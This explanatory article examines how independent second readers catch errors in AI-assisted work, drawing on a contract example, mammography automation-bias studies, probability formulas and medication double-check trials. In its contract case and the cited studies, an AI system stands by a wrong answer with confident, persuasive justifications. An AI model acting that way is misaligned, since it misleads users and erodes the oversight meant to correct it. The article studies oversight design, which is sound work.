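# Independent second readers as a check on AI-assisted work

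## What an independent second reader is meant to catch

An independent second reader judges a piece of work before anyone uses it, having taken no part in producing it. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence. Newspapers have copy editors, programmers review one another's changes, many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and nurses check each other's calculations before giving certain drugs. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) gives the usual reason in *Independent Double Checks*, which is that practitioners detect other people's errors better than their own.

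AI has given second readers a new job, which is to catch the AI's mistakes that the first person has come to believe. People now use chatbots and similar tools to draft memos, summarise documents, write software and suggest diagnoses. These tools run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate more of it. They make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose. The user sometimes notices a mistake, but sometimes believes it and passes on work that looks sound to them.

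### A misread clause

A hypothetical case shows where a second reader fits. A company is about to sign a three-year contract for warehouse software, and a director asks an analyst whether the company could leave early. Clause 14 allows the customer to terminate on 90 days' notice, but the notice cannot expire before the second anniversary of the start date. The company therefore cannot leave during the first two years.

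The chain begins with the **AI output**. The analyst asks an AI system to summarize the contract. The system returns a tidy page that includes the customer's right to leave at any time on 90 days' notice but omits the proviso.

The analyst is the **first user**, the person who works with the AI system and hands on the result. The analyst is careful enough to open clause 14, notice the words about the second anniversary and ask the system whether they change the answer. According to the system's long reply, the anniversary only fixes the date of the first price review, and a 90-day exit is standard in contracts of this type. This reply is an AI-written justification, meaning the reasons, explanations or highlighted evidence that an AI system supplies for its output. It sounds much like what a lawyer would say, and the analyst, who is not a lawyer, accepts it. The misreading is now an AI-reinforced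 error, a mistake that an AI system introduced or confirmed and that the first user believes to be right.

Some real systems do stick to their answers like this. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports on 72 management consultants who tried to check the output of GPT-4, an older model. The harder they pushed, the more forcefully its replies supported the first answer. But Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that small models with enough space to reason corrected between a third and a half of their wrong answers when a user merely expressed doubt. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that small models corrected almost no wrong answers when the user only expressed doubt, but many when the user supplied the right answer. The results may differ because Lee's questions came with four options to reason about, while Tran's asked for short facts.

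So the system in the example might well have corrected itself, but the analyst cannot judge its answer by its manner, which is just as courteous and firm when the model is wrong as when it is right. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models and found that they validated the user in 85% of replies and kept the original claim in 65%. Most of the apologies came with an unchanged claim. Keeping the claim was often right, because about 96% of the answers to factual questions were correct to begin with.

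The next step is the **handover**, in which the analyst writes in a memo that the company can leave at any time on 90 days' notice, and cites clause 14. The clause number is correct, but the memo leaves out the doubt, the query and the system's reply, and it might not even show that the analyst used AI.

The **second reader** is a colleague who has had nothing to do with the contract and now receives the memo. How much they can help depends heavily on what they are given. If they get only the memo, they will find almost nothing wrong, because it is clear, coherent and answers the question. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to overrule, and intentions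 that fit the role. A colleague without the contract lacks the relevant information, however diligent they are.

If the colleague is given the contract too, but reads the memo before turning to clause 14, this is a primed check, a second reading made after the reader has seen or heard the answer. The danger is anchoring, which here means that seeing someone else's answer first pulls the reader's own judgement towards it. Someone who has just read "at any time" may well take the proviso for a detail about something else, as the analyst did. In a blind check, the colleague would get only the contract and the director's question, work out an answer, and then compare it with the memo. Doctors also use "anchoring" for fixing on one's own first impression, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) applies it to clinicians in that sense.

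If the colleague decides that the company cannot leave for two years, someone has to settle the disagreement. In **arbitration**, a further person or panel makes the final decision, usually because two readers disagree. Here that might be the company's lawyer. The analyst could decide more quickly, but already has a page of reasons for the wrong answer. For hospitals, Amoei and colleagues recommend sending a disagreement between a clinician and a model to an independent second clinician, because deferring to either side would weaken the independence that made the comparison useful. The colleague can also be wrong. Each false alarm, in which a reader flags sound work as wrong, takes up the lawyer's time and makes the colleague somewhat less credible.

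The last step is **release**, when the memo reaches the director and the company acts on it. Two figures describe how the chain has performed by then. The catch rate is the share of errors a reader detects out of those that reach that reader. The escape rate is the share of errors that pass every check.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms call the analyst's problem automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated instruction without verifying it against other information, or despite contradicting information. They make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. Kahn, Probasco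 and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the same division for driver-assistance systems and missile defence.

Clause 14 led to an error of commission. Skitka also distinguishes between people who make such errors because they never look at the other evidence and people who look but discount it. The analyst had the source document open but accepted the system's explanation for discounting it, so a rule telling staff to open the document would not have helped.

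The summary may also leave out something important. Suppose clause 22 renews the contract for a further three years unless the customer objects six months before it ends. This bears directly on the director's question, but the summary omits it, the analyst doesn't think to ask about it, and the memo omits it too. This error is harder for a second reader to catch than the one about clause 14. A colleague could compare every sentence of the memo with the contract, correct the mistake about notice, and still miss the renewal, because no sentence in the memo refers to it. To find it, the colleague has to start from the contract and ask what a director who wants to leave would need to know.

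Experience offers limited protection against *complacency*, the related habit of monitoring a machine less closely when other tasks compete for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias has substantially reduced doctors' accuracy in experiments.

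### The human already in the loop

Organisations worried about AI mistakes often promise a "human in the loop", meaning a person who looks at the output before it takes effect. The company in the contract case had one. The analyst read the source, spotted the awkward words and asked about them, which is more than many procedures require. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors, and the EDPS warns that adding a person to a process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

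A second reader is a different safeguard because they have not had the conversation that produced the mistake. The analyst took the doubt back into that conversation, where the system readily answered it. The researchers whose work Walsh describes advise users to check facts outside the chat for much the same reason. A company that counts the analyst's own review as the second reading has no independent second reader.

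### Three meanings of "independent"

The word "independent" covers several conditions, and a reader can satisfy the easiest of them while failing the rest.

The easiest kind of independence to establish is that the reader **did not make the work**, which an organisation chart can show. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains that IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, asks for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Those requirements keep checkers from reviewing their own work or answering to the people who did it. They do not cover what checkers have read beforehand or whether they would make the same mistakes as the developer.

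A stricter condition is that the reader **has not seen the answer**. ISMP considers a double check independent only if two people check separately, neither knowing the other's result. A nurse who holds up a syringe, names the dose and asks a colleague to confirm it has already steered the colleague. In one study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence essential to a double check, and three quarters preferred to do the check together. Under the "four-eyes principle", a common name for two-person review, EDPS allows both a sequential form, in which one person reviews the other's decision, and a parallel form, in which both decide without knowledge of each other.

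The hardest condition to meet is that the reader **does not share the first user's sources of error**. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise inside one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors that arise in the surroundings, such as a confusing drug label. Another person will rarely make the identical slip, but may easily misread the same label. A badly drafted clause 14 could likewise mislead both readers. The AI system can also be a shared source of error, since a colleague who avoids the memo but pastes the contract into the same system may get the same misreading. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, argues that switching to a different company's model helps only partly, because different models make partly different errors but still need something outside themselves to check against. For the memo, that means the contract and what the director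 needs to know.

Ghanem puts the condition into a formula, drawing on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee on software failures. Let *b* be the chance that the first user's work gets a particular clause wrong, and *t* the chance that the second reader misses that mistake. Both vary from clause to clause. If the two people fail independently on any given clause, then across all clauses the chance that a mistake is both present and missed is

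P = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average and Cov, the covariance, measures whether the clauses that trouble one person also trouble the other. Take a contract in which half the clauses are easy and half are hard. The first user gets 2% of the easy ones wrong and 18% of the hard ones, an average of 10%. The second reader misses 5% of mistakes in easy clauses and 35% in hard ones, an average of 20%. Multiplying the averages predicts that 2% of clauses will carry an undetected mistake. The true figure is 3.2%, because the reader is weakest where the mistakes are most common. Neither person has seen the other's answer, and neither has been careless.

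Independence in this sense belongs to a pair of people, or of people and machines, and never to one reader alone. Four ways of checking the memo come out like this:

| Who checks, and how | Did not make the work | Has not seen the answer | Does not share the sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst rereads the memo a week later | No | No | No |
| A teammate, also not a lawyer, reads the memo and then clause 14 | Yes | No | No |
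| A teammate puts the contract and the question to the same AI system | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lawyer answers the question from the contract, without AI | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

The second row is probably what most offices mean by a second pair of eyes. Even the lawyer is marked only "mostly", because if the analyst's copy of the contract lacks a later amendment, the lawyer who receives that copy will miss it too.

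### Catching, repeating and relaxing

ISMP cites studies in which double checks caught up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of one in ten to one in 200, although some of the other studies it lists found far lower catch rates. A second reader may also repeat the mistake, through anchoring or a shared source of error, and the director then receives a flawed memo that two people have endorsed.

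The formula also leaves out the possibility that the first user's error rate depends on who reads the work afterwards. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees with Scott Sagan that guards at nuclear facilities, unlike spare parts in a machine, affect each other's performance, and extends the point to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three ways in which Sagan thought extra guards could reduce security. "Common-mode error" is a failure that spreads through the whole system from one cause. In "social shirking", each guard leaves the work to the others, and in "overcompensation", people take more risks because they feel protected.

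The last two can easily happen in office work. An analyst who knows that a colleague will read the memo may drop the doubt about the second anniversary a little sooner. The colleague may skim the memo, knowing that the analyst has already questioned the system. The director sees that two people have approved the memo and decides not to pay for a lawyer. If the colleague catches half the errors, but the analyst lets twice as many through because the colleague is there, the director receives as many wrong memos as before and trusts them more.

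## How wrong AI output passes one reader, and what a second can add

The contract case was hypothetical, but radiologists have measured the same problem in breast screening. A tissue test or a few years of follow-up shows who had cancer, so researchers can count how many cancers a reader misses with and without AI. They can use those counts to estimate what a second reader would add.

### Mammograms the AI got wrong

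In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms. The readers first worked unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI system that marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes. The set had 26 cancers that the AI marked, 14 cancers that it did not mark, 14 healthy mammograms that it wrongly marked and six that it correctly left unmarked. The full study was published in *Radiology* in July 2026.

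On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) fell from 71% to 39%. Both rounds used the same images, and these readers had found most of the cancers in them six weeks earlier.

The readers also looked around slightly less. On these cases their gaze paused 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. That is about 11 pauses instead of 12 in a 25-second reading, the median length that AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives for cases without any AI marks. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search, but one fewer pause seems too little to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, much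 as the analyst looked at clause 14 and accepted a reason to discount it.

More surprisingly, on the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, readers' median specificity, the share of healthy mammograms that a reader correctly passes, rose from 21% to 39% with AI. If they had simply followed the AI, they should have raised more false alarms. On one of these mammograms, AuntMinnie reports, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when unaided and only two did so with AI, although the AI had placed three marks on the images. The highest of its scores was 35 out of 100, which may have reassured them. Their pauses on the wrongly marked cases were also slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds against 0.56. These mammograms were unusual, though, since unaided readers wrongly flagged about four in five of them.

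Readers with AI flagged fewer cases whether or not there was a cancer, so part of the effect could be a general reluctance to flag in the AI-aided round, which always came second. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the drop in flags was larger on the missed cancers (32 percentage points) than on the healthy mammograms (18 points), and according to Hall the readers' gaze changed only where the AI was wrong. Taib and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one vendor's software on readers with little experience of using AI. The study had ten readers and 14 missed cancers, so the size of the drop is much less certain than its direction.

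An earlier experiment found that wrong positive advice could do great damage as well. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast-imaging findings, which helps determine what happens to the patient next. As RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* recounts, the radiologists saw a suggested category for each image. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

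| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm compared with having no AI, because the left-hand column includes any help from correct suggestions. The AI was also simulated, and the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged readers to trust it. Taib's study used a real product, Lunit, and compared each reader's results with and without it, so it is better evidence of how much harm the AI's mistakes do. The two studies' results on false positives may differ because Dratsch's readers saw a complete answer, while Lunit only marked a region and readers had to decide what it was.

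### Errors that survive editing

Most people who check AI output are reading text, where mistakes are harder to count. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) came close to a direct test of this kind of checking at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. For each of 100 admissions, they collected two summaries of the patient's stay, one by the patient's own doctors and one by an AI tool in the hospital's record system. Ten residents, who are doctors still in training, spent ten minutes with each patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing which came from the AI.

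The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. Eight senior physicians, who also did not know the source, then compared the edited versions, making 200 comparisons. They rated the AI-drafted accounts as more complete. But they found the doctor-drafted account freer of false statements in 52 comparisons, and the AI-drafted account freer of them in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences in the doctors' favour were slight.

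False statements in AI drafts got past a doctor who had just read the record. William Small, the lead author, warns in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that an AI tool can convince clinicians that its text is correct. The study is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. The researchers did not count the false statements before editing, so the AI drafts may have started with more of them, and the residents may have removed the same share from both kinds of text. Deference to a machine is also an unlikely explanation, unless the residents guessed which drafts were the AI's. Fluent writing could have the same effect on a reader who doesn't know its source.

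*Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), a commentary on the study, adds that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too little time to notice subtle errors. The tool also ran on older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could take in only a limited amount of text, so it had to summarise summaries and often muddled the order of events. Newer models don't need that workaround, and their drafts may well contain fewer errors for a resident to miss.

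The senior physicians were in effect second readers, and they did not agree closely with each other, so a different second reader would have objected to different things. When two of them rated the same pair of accounts on a five-point scale, they gave exactly the same rating 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging, though they were usually within one step of each other.

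A first reader also changes the mix of errors that reaches a second reader. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford. Clinicians used 132 of them. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so the clinicians were evidently screening out bad drafts. Replies that used the wrong patient's name or left a question unanswered were rarer among the used drafts. Subtler omissions were relatively more common, such as failing to refer a patient for urgent care or to say which symptoms should prompt a return visit.

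The evidence for that shift is weak. The drafts that clinicians used contained only 36 errors, the increases amount to one or two errors each, and the checker's labels fully matched a physician's on only half of a sample of 100 messages. The clinicians may also have corrected some of the errors before sending the replies. Still, some shift is likely, because people reject drafts for the faults they can see. A second reader can therefore expect fewer errors, but the remaining ones will be harder to find.

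### Better on average, worse where the AI is wrong

Correct AI advice often raises average accuracy. In an experiment like Taib's, described in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, they spent more time looking at the regions that contained lesions and were better at telling the women with cancer from those without. The improvement was in the area under the curve, which measures how well a reader's ratings rank cancers above healthy cases. The researchers found no evidence of a difference in sensitivity or specificity. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports on a larger study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate to about that of breast-imaging specialists.

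The gain can be large when the AI writes the diagnosis itself. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* compared radiologists' diagnoses from brain MRI findings with and without text from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. Of 500 diagnoses, 362 were right both times and ten were wrong both times. The AI's text led the radiologists to correct 104 wrong diagnoses and to replace 24 right ones with wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 77% to 93%. Those 24 are clear examples of AI-reinforced errors, because the radiologists had the right answer when they worked alone.

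A second reader has little to do when the AI helped. The reader is needed for cases like the 24, and an average over all 500 is a very poor measure of how well anyone would catch them.

### Why two readers miss the same things

The formula from the contract example also works for two readers who check the same cases. Write *m*₁(*x*) for the chance that the first reader misses the error in case *x*, and *m*₂(*x*) for the chance that the second reader misses it. If the two work separately, the chance that both miss it is *m*₁(*x*) × *m*₂(*x*), and the escape rate is the average of that product over all the cases:

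P(both miss) = E[*m*₁ × *m*₂] = E[*m*₁] × E[*m*₂] + Cov(*m*₁, *m*₂)

Experiments in software engineering showed that the covariance is usually not zero. To make critical systems safer, engineers tried the expensive method of having separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail independently. In experiments, the versions tended to fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in their review of the field, *Modeling software design diversity*, that no one can assume failures are independent, and that it is hard to measure how dependent they are.

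Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others for any programmer to handle. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the example of flight-control software, for which landing in turbulent wind is harder than flying level in calm air. If one version has failed, the input was probably a hard one, and so the other version is more likely to fail as well. This happens even if the teams never spoke to each other. In the simplest case both readers, or both programs, find exactly the same cases hard. Then *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the same function *m*, and the formula becomes

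P(both miss) = E[*m*]² + Var(*m*)

Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It is zero if every case is equally hard and positive otherwise. So whenever difficulty varies, two readers who work in the same way will do worse together than you would predict from their separate scores. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same holds for repeating any one method of finding faults, which is why a second round of the same test usually finds less than the first.

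In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. A task that is hard with one method may be easy with the other, which lowers the covariance. The covariance can become negative, in which case the pair does better than independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues admit this is unlikely for two versions of a program, but they think real gains are more plausible when two people or procedures look for faults in the same work. For example, testing a program may reveal faults that a close reading of the code misses, and vice versa.

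They also warn that a method can find many faults and still make a system only a little safer, because some faults matter far more than others. In the contract memo, a colleague who corrects nine misspelled names but misses the automatic renewal has a catch rate of 90% and has hardly helped the director. The formula can account for this by giving more weight in the average to cases where an error would do more harm.

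### A worked example

The mammogram results supply numbers for the formula. Among cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers who saw the AI output missed 61%, and unaided readers missed 29%. These are medians from a specially selected set of 60 cases, so they can illustrate how the formula works but not estimate what happens in a clinic. The illustration assumes for now that all cancers of this type are equally hard to detect, so that two readers miss them independently, and that a cancer goes undetected only if both readers miss it.

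Out of 100 such cancers, the first reader, working with the AI, misses 61. If the second reader sees the same AI output, that reader also misses 61% of those, leaving 37 cancers undetected. If the second reader works blind, without seeing the AI output, only 18 go undetected. With two unaided readers, about eight would. The same people read with and without the AI in the study, so the blind reader is no more skilled than the aided one.

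Now drop the assumption that all the cancers are equally hard. Suppose that an unaided reader misses half of them 5% of the time and the other half 53% of the time. The average is still 29%, but two unaided readers now both miss

(0.05 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.53) ÷ 2 = 14%

and not 8%. More than nine in ten of the cancers that the first reader misses come from the hard half, so the second reader mostly sees hard ones. That reader catches 71% of all the cancers but only about 51% of those that the first reader missed. If the missing AI marks raise the chance of a miss by 32 points in both halves, the other pairs get worse too:

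| Who reads the cancers that the AI failed to mark | Both miss, if all are equally hard | Both miss, if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with AI | 37% | 43% |
| One reader with AI, one blind | 18% | 23% |
| Two unaided readers | 8% | 14% |

A second reader with different weaknesses would help more. The first reader, still unaided, misses 5% of the cancers in one half and 53% in the other. With a second reader just like the first, both would miss 14% of all the cancers. A second reader who misses 29% in each half would reduce that to 8%, and one whose strengths are exactly the reverse of the first's would reduce it to under 3%. All three second readers have the same average score. Even someone clearly worse, who misses 40% in each half, would reduce the 14% to about 12%. An organisation that picks second readers only by their individual accuracy could easily choose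 the wrong person.

This also explains why the evidence that AI makes readers better on average doesn't conflict with the evidence that a second reader may do better without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI marks 900 of 1,000 cancers, and that readers miss 10% of those 900 with the AI and 20% without it. For the 100 cancers the AI doesn't mark, this example uses the 61% and 29% from before. It also assumes that the cancers within each group are equally hard.

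| Readers | Cancers missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One unaided reader | 209 |
| One reader with AI | 151 |
| Two readers with AI | 46 |
| Two unaided readers | 44 |
| One reader with AI, one blind | 36 |

A reader working alone clearly does better with the AI. But giving it to both readers loses the whole advantage, because both become less likely to find the same 100 cancers that it misses. The mixed pair does best here because the AI helps one reader with the 900 it marks, while the other reader is no less likely to find the remaining 100. This ranking depends on the invented figures. If the AI marked 990 of the 1,000 cancers, two readers with AI would do best. The case for a blind second reader is strongest where the AI still misses a fair number of errors and a person working without it can find them.

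### The price in false alarms

So far a single flag from either reader has been enough to stop an error. The same rule applies to sound work. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of sound cases, and they do so independently, the chance that at least one of them flags a sound case is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

which is nearly twice the rate for one reader. Someone then has to look at each of those cases again, and in breast screening a woman may be called back for tests she did not need.

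Covariance helps the organisation here, because two readers who find the same sound cases suspicious raise many of the same false alarms, and their combined rate stays closer to 5%. Readers with different weaknesses are more likely to raise different alarms, so the pair that lets the fewest errors through can be the most expensive to run. The mammogram figures show the same trade-off. Assuming independence again, two readers with AI would between them flag 85% of the healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, one reader with AI and one without would flag 92%, and two readers without AI would flag 96%. The selection favoured difficult mammograms, so the rates for ordinary ones would be far lower.

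An organisation could instead act only when both readers flag an error. That would cut false alarms from 5% to 0.25%, but an error would escape whenever either reader missed it. Under this rule, two unaided readers would let through 50% of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, against 29% for one reader. It makes more sense to let either reader flag an error and send disagreements to an arbitrator. Arbitration can remove many of the false alarms, as long as the arbitrator does not also dismiss the errors that only one reader found.

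## Blind checks and checks that see the first verdict

In the mammogram example, a blind second reader missed half as many cancers as one who saw the AI output. Outside radiology, second readers usually see a colleague's finished answer, which is more persuasive than a mark on an image. Seeing the answer can change what they look for, where they stop looking and how much evidence they want before they disagree.

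### How a known answer changes the reading

A colleague who gets only the warehouse contract and the director's question has to search for every term that affects ending the contract early. If the colleague also gets the analyst's memo, the job shrinks to checking whether clause 14 lets the customer terminate on 90 days' notice, which it does. The same clause contains the proviso about the second anniversary, but the colleague now reads it as a detail to reconcile with the memo's answer.

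Seeing the first verdict also makes it harder to disagree. Suppose the colleague thinks the analyst gets such questions right 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1 that the memo is right. The colleague then notices the proviso about the second anniversary and judges that wording ten times as likely if the memo is wrong as if it is right. The odds fall to 19 to 10, a 66% chance that the memo is right, so the colleague approves it. A reader who began with even odds would conclude from the same wording that the memo was 91% likely to be wrong.

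The primed colleague reasonably treats the analyst's record as evidence, which should make the colleague's opinion more accurate on average. But the director already has the analyst's opinion, and the colleague's approval mostly repeats it. The company needed to know what someone else would conclude from the contract itself. Priming can therefore weaken a check even when the reader is careful and unbiased.

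### Nurses who check each other's doses

Hospitals have tried second checks on a large scale. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that they should stop requiring two nurses to check most drugs. The argument relies heavily on a study by Westbrook's team at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had a second check then compared what each child received with the medical record.

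Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses were not to tell each other any details about the drug before or during the check. They did an independent check for 36 of those doses (1.0%). For 3,296 (92.5%), the check was primed, meaning one nurse gave the other information at one or more steps. For the remaining 231 (6.5%), the check was incomplete or missing.

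| Hospital policy | Doses with a full double check | Errors per 100 doses | Doses without one | Errors per 100 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 3,332 | 72 | 231 | 71 |
| Double check optional | 416 | 29 | 1,161 | 37 |

The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except early or late doses. Where policy required a double check, they found no evidence that it reduced errors. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and settings, they found that the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

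The study's weak point is its comparison group, which was not randomly assigned. It consisted of 231 doses for which nurses skipped the check or left it unfinished, and they may have done so when a dose looked easy. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics, but they could not adjust for how sure a nurse felt. They also counted unfinished checks as no check, which would make any benefit look smaller. The confidence interval includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. The study had only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence helps.

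When the check was optional, checked doses had fewer errors than unchecked ones, although only seven of the 416 checks were independent. A primed check may therefore help when a nurse asks for it because something looks odd, since the second nurse then has a reason to look closely. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which fits that explanation. But nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in general.

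*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), an earlier systematic review that Westbrook co-wrote, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. The review concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors.

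The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. ISMP pointed out that none of the 13 studies compared the error rates of independent and primed checks, so hospitals had no grounds for abandoning independence. It also said that all seven studies that tested for an effect had found fewer errors with double checks. The two sides seem to differ partly because ISMP counts the direction of each result, while the review's conclusions depend on statistical significance. ISMP still recommends only a few independent checks, reserved for the drugs and tasks most likely to cause serious harm.

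ISMP relies in part on *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018), which reports a simulated trial. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs who had to single-check. Most pairs in both groups missed the errors, and with so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. ISMP describes these double checks as independent, but it also mentions cases in which a more experienced nurse talked a less experienced one out of a suspicion. That could not have happened if both had recorded their results before speaking.

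In March 2026, Westbrook's team published a randomised trial of truly independent checks. In a simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave doses with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with a second check.

| Nurses | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
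| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The independent check clearly helped the experienced nurses, while the apparent drop among the newer ones could easily be chance. But the overall gain is smaller than two separate readers should produce. If each nurse caught 66.3% of the errors and their misses were independent, a pair would catch 1 − 0.337², or 89%. The shortfall is probably due in part to errors that are hard for everyone. Reduced effort may also contribute, since newer nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Westbrook attributes this to "social loafing", the tendency to try less hard at a shared task. Researchers have also found it in aviation. Hiding the first nurse's result does not prevent it, because both nurses still know that someone else is checking.

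The trial compared independent checks with single checks, but not with checks by readers who had seen the first verdict. It supports using an independent second reader, at least an experienced one, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from withholding that verdict.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners have a stronger reason to worry about primed checks, because in a well-documented case several experts confirmed the same mistake. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. An examiner there marked seven features of the print and searched a database of fingerprints from more than 47 million people. The search returned the closest candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

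The examiner declared that the print matched Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit reviewed it and agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and a court-appointed expert also found that the print was his. On 19 May the Spanish police announced that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, and Mayfield went free the next day.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, attributes much of the error to the similarity of the prints. Up to ten features of Mayfield's fingerprint were in the same relative positions as features of Daoud's. That is extremely rare for two people chosen at random, but the database search picks out the most similar prints among millions, so it is good at finding innocent people whose prints closely resemble the one being searched for. One fingerprint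 expert told the inspector general that 25 to 30 wrong identifications had come before a certification board in 14 years, and that all but one had started with a computer search. An AI system that offers the most plausible reading of a contract creates a similar problem, because its mistakes are likely to look right to the next reader too.

The FBI's examiners could have avoided the error despite the similarity. They also relied on five features that Daoud's finger turned out not to have. These spots were blurred or ambiguous in the crime-scene print, and none was among the seven features that the first examiner had marked before seeing Mayfield's prints. The inspector general concluded that the examiners found details in the blurred print because they could see them in Mayfield's clear one. A second print may affect even the first step of an examination, deciding whether the crime-scene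 print is usable. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more inclined to call a crime-scene print usable when they saw it beside a known print from someone else than when they saw it alone.

It is less clear how much harm the primed verification did. Several outside experts on a panel convened by the FBI thought that knowing the first verdict had tainted the later examinations. The head of the unit admitted that respect for the first two examiners had biased his own review, though he was not the formal verifier and did not do a full examination. The verifier refused to be interviewed and had not written down his reasons. But he was a highly regarded retired examiner who did not depend on the first examiner for work or promotion, and he had waited to see Mayfield's original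 inked prints before deciding.

The inspector general did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error, largely because the court's expert made the same mistake although he had no FBI colleagues to defer to. This is evidence against deference to colleagues as the explanation, but the expert could still have been anchored by the FBI's verdict. He later said that when he noticed eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He worked outside the FBI, but his check was not blind. The case shows that successive checks can fail when the checkers know the first verdict, but it leaves open whether a blind check would have succeeded.

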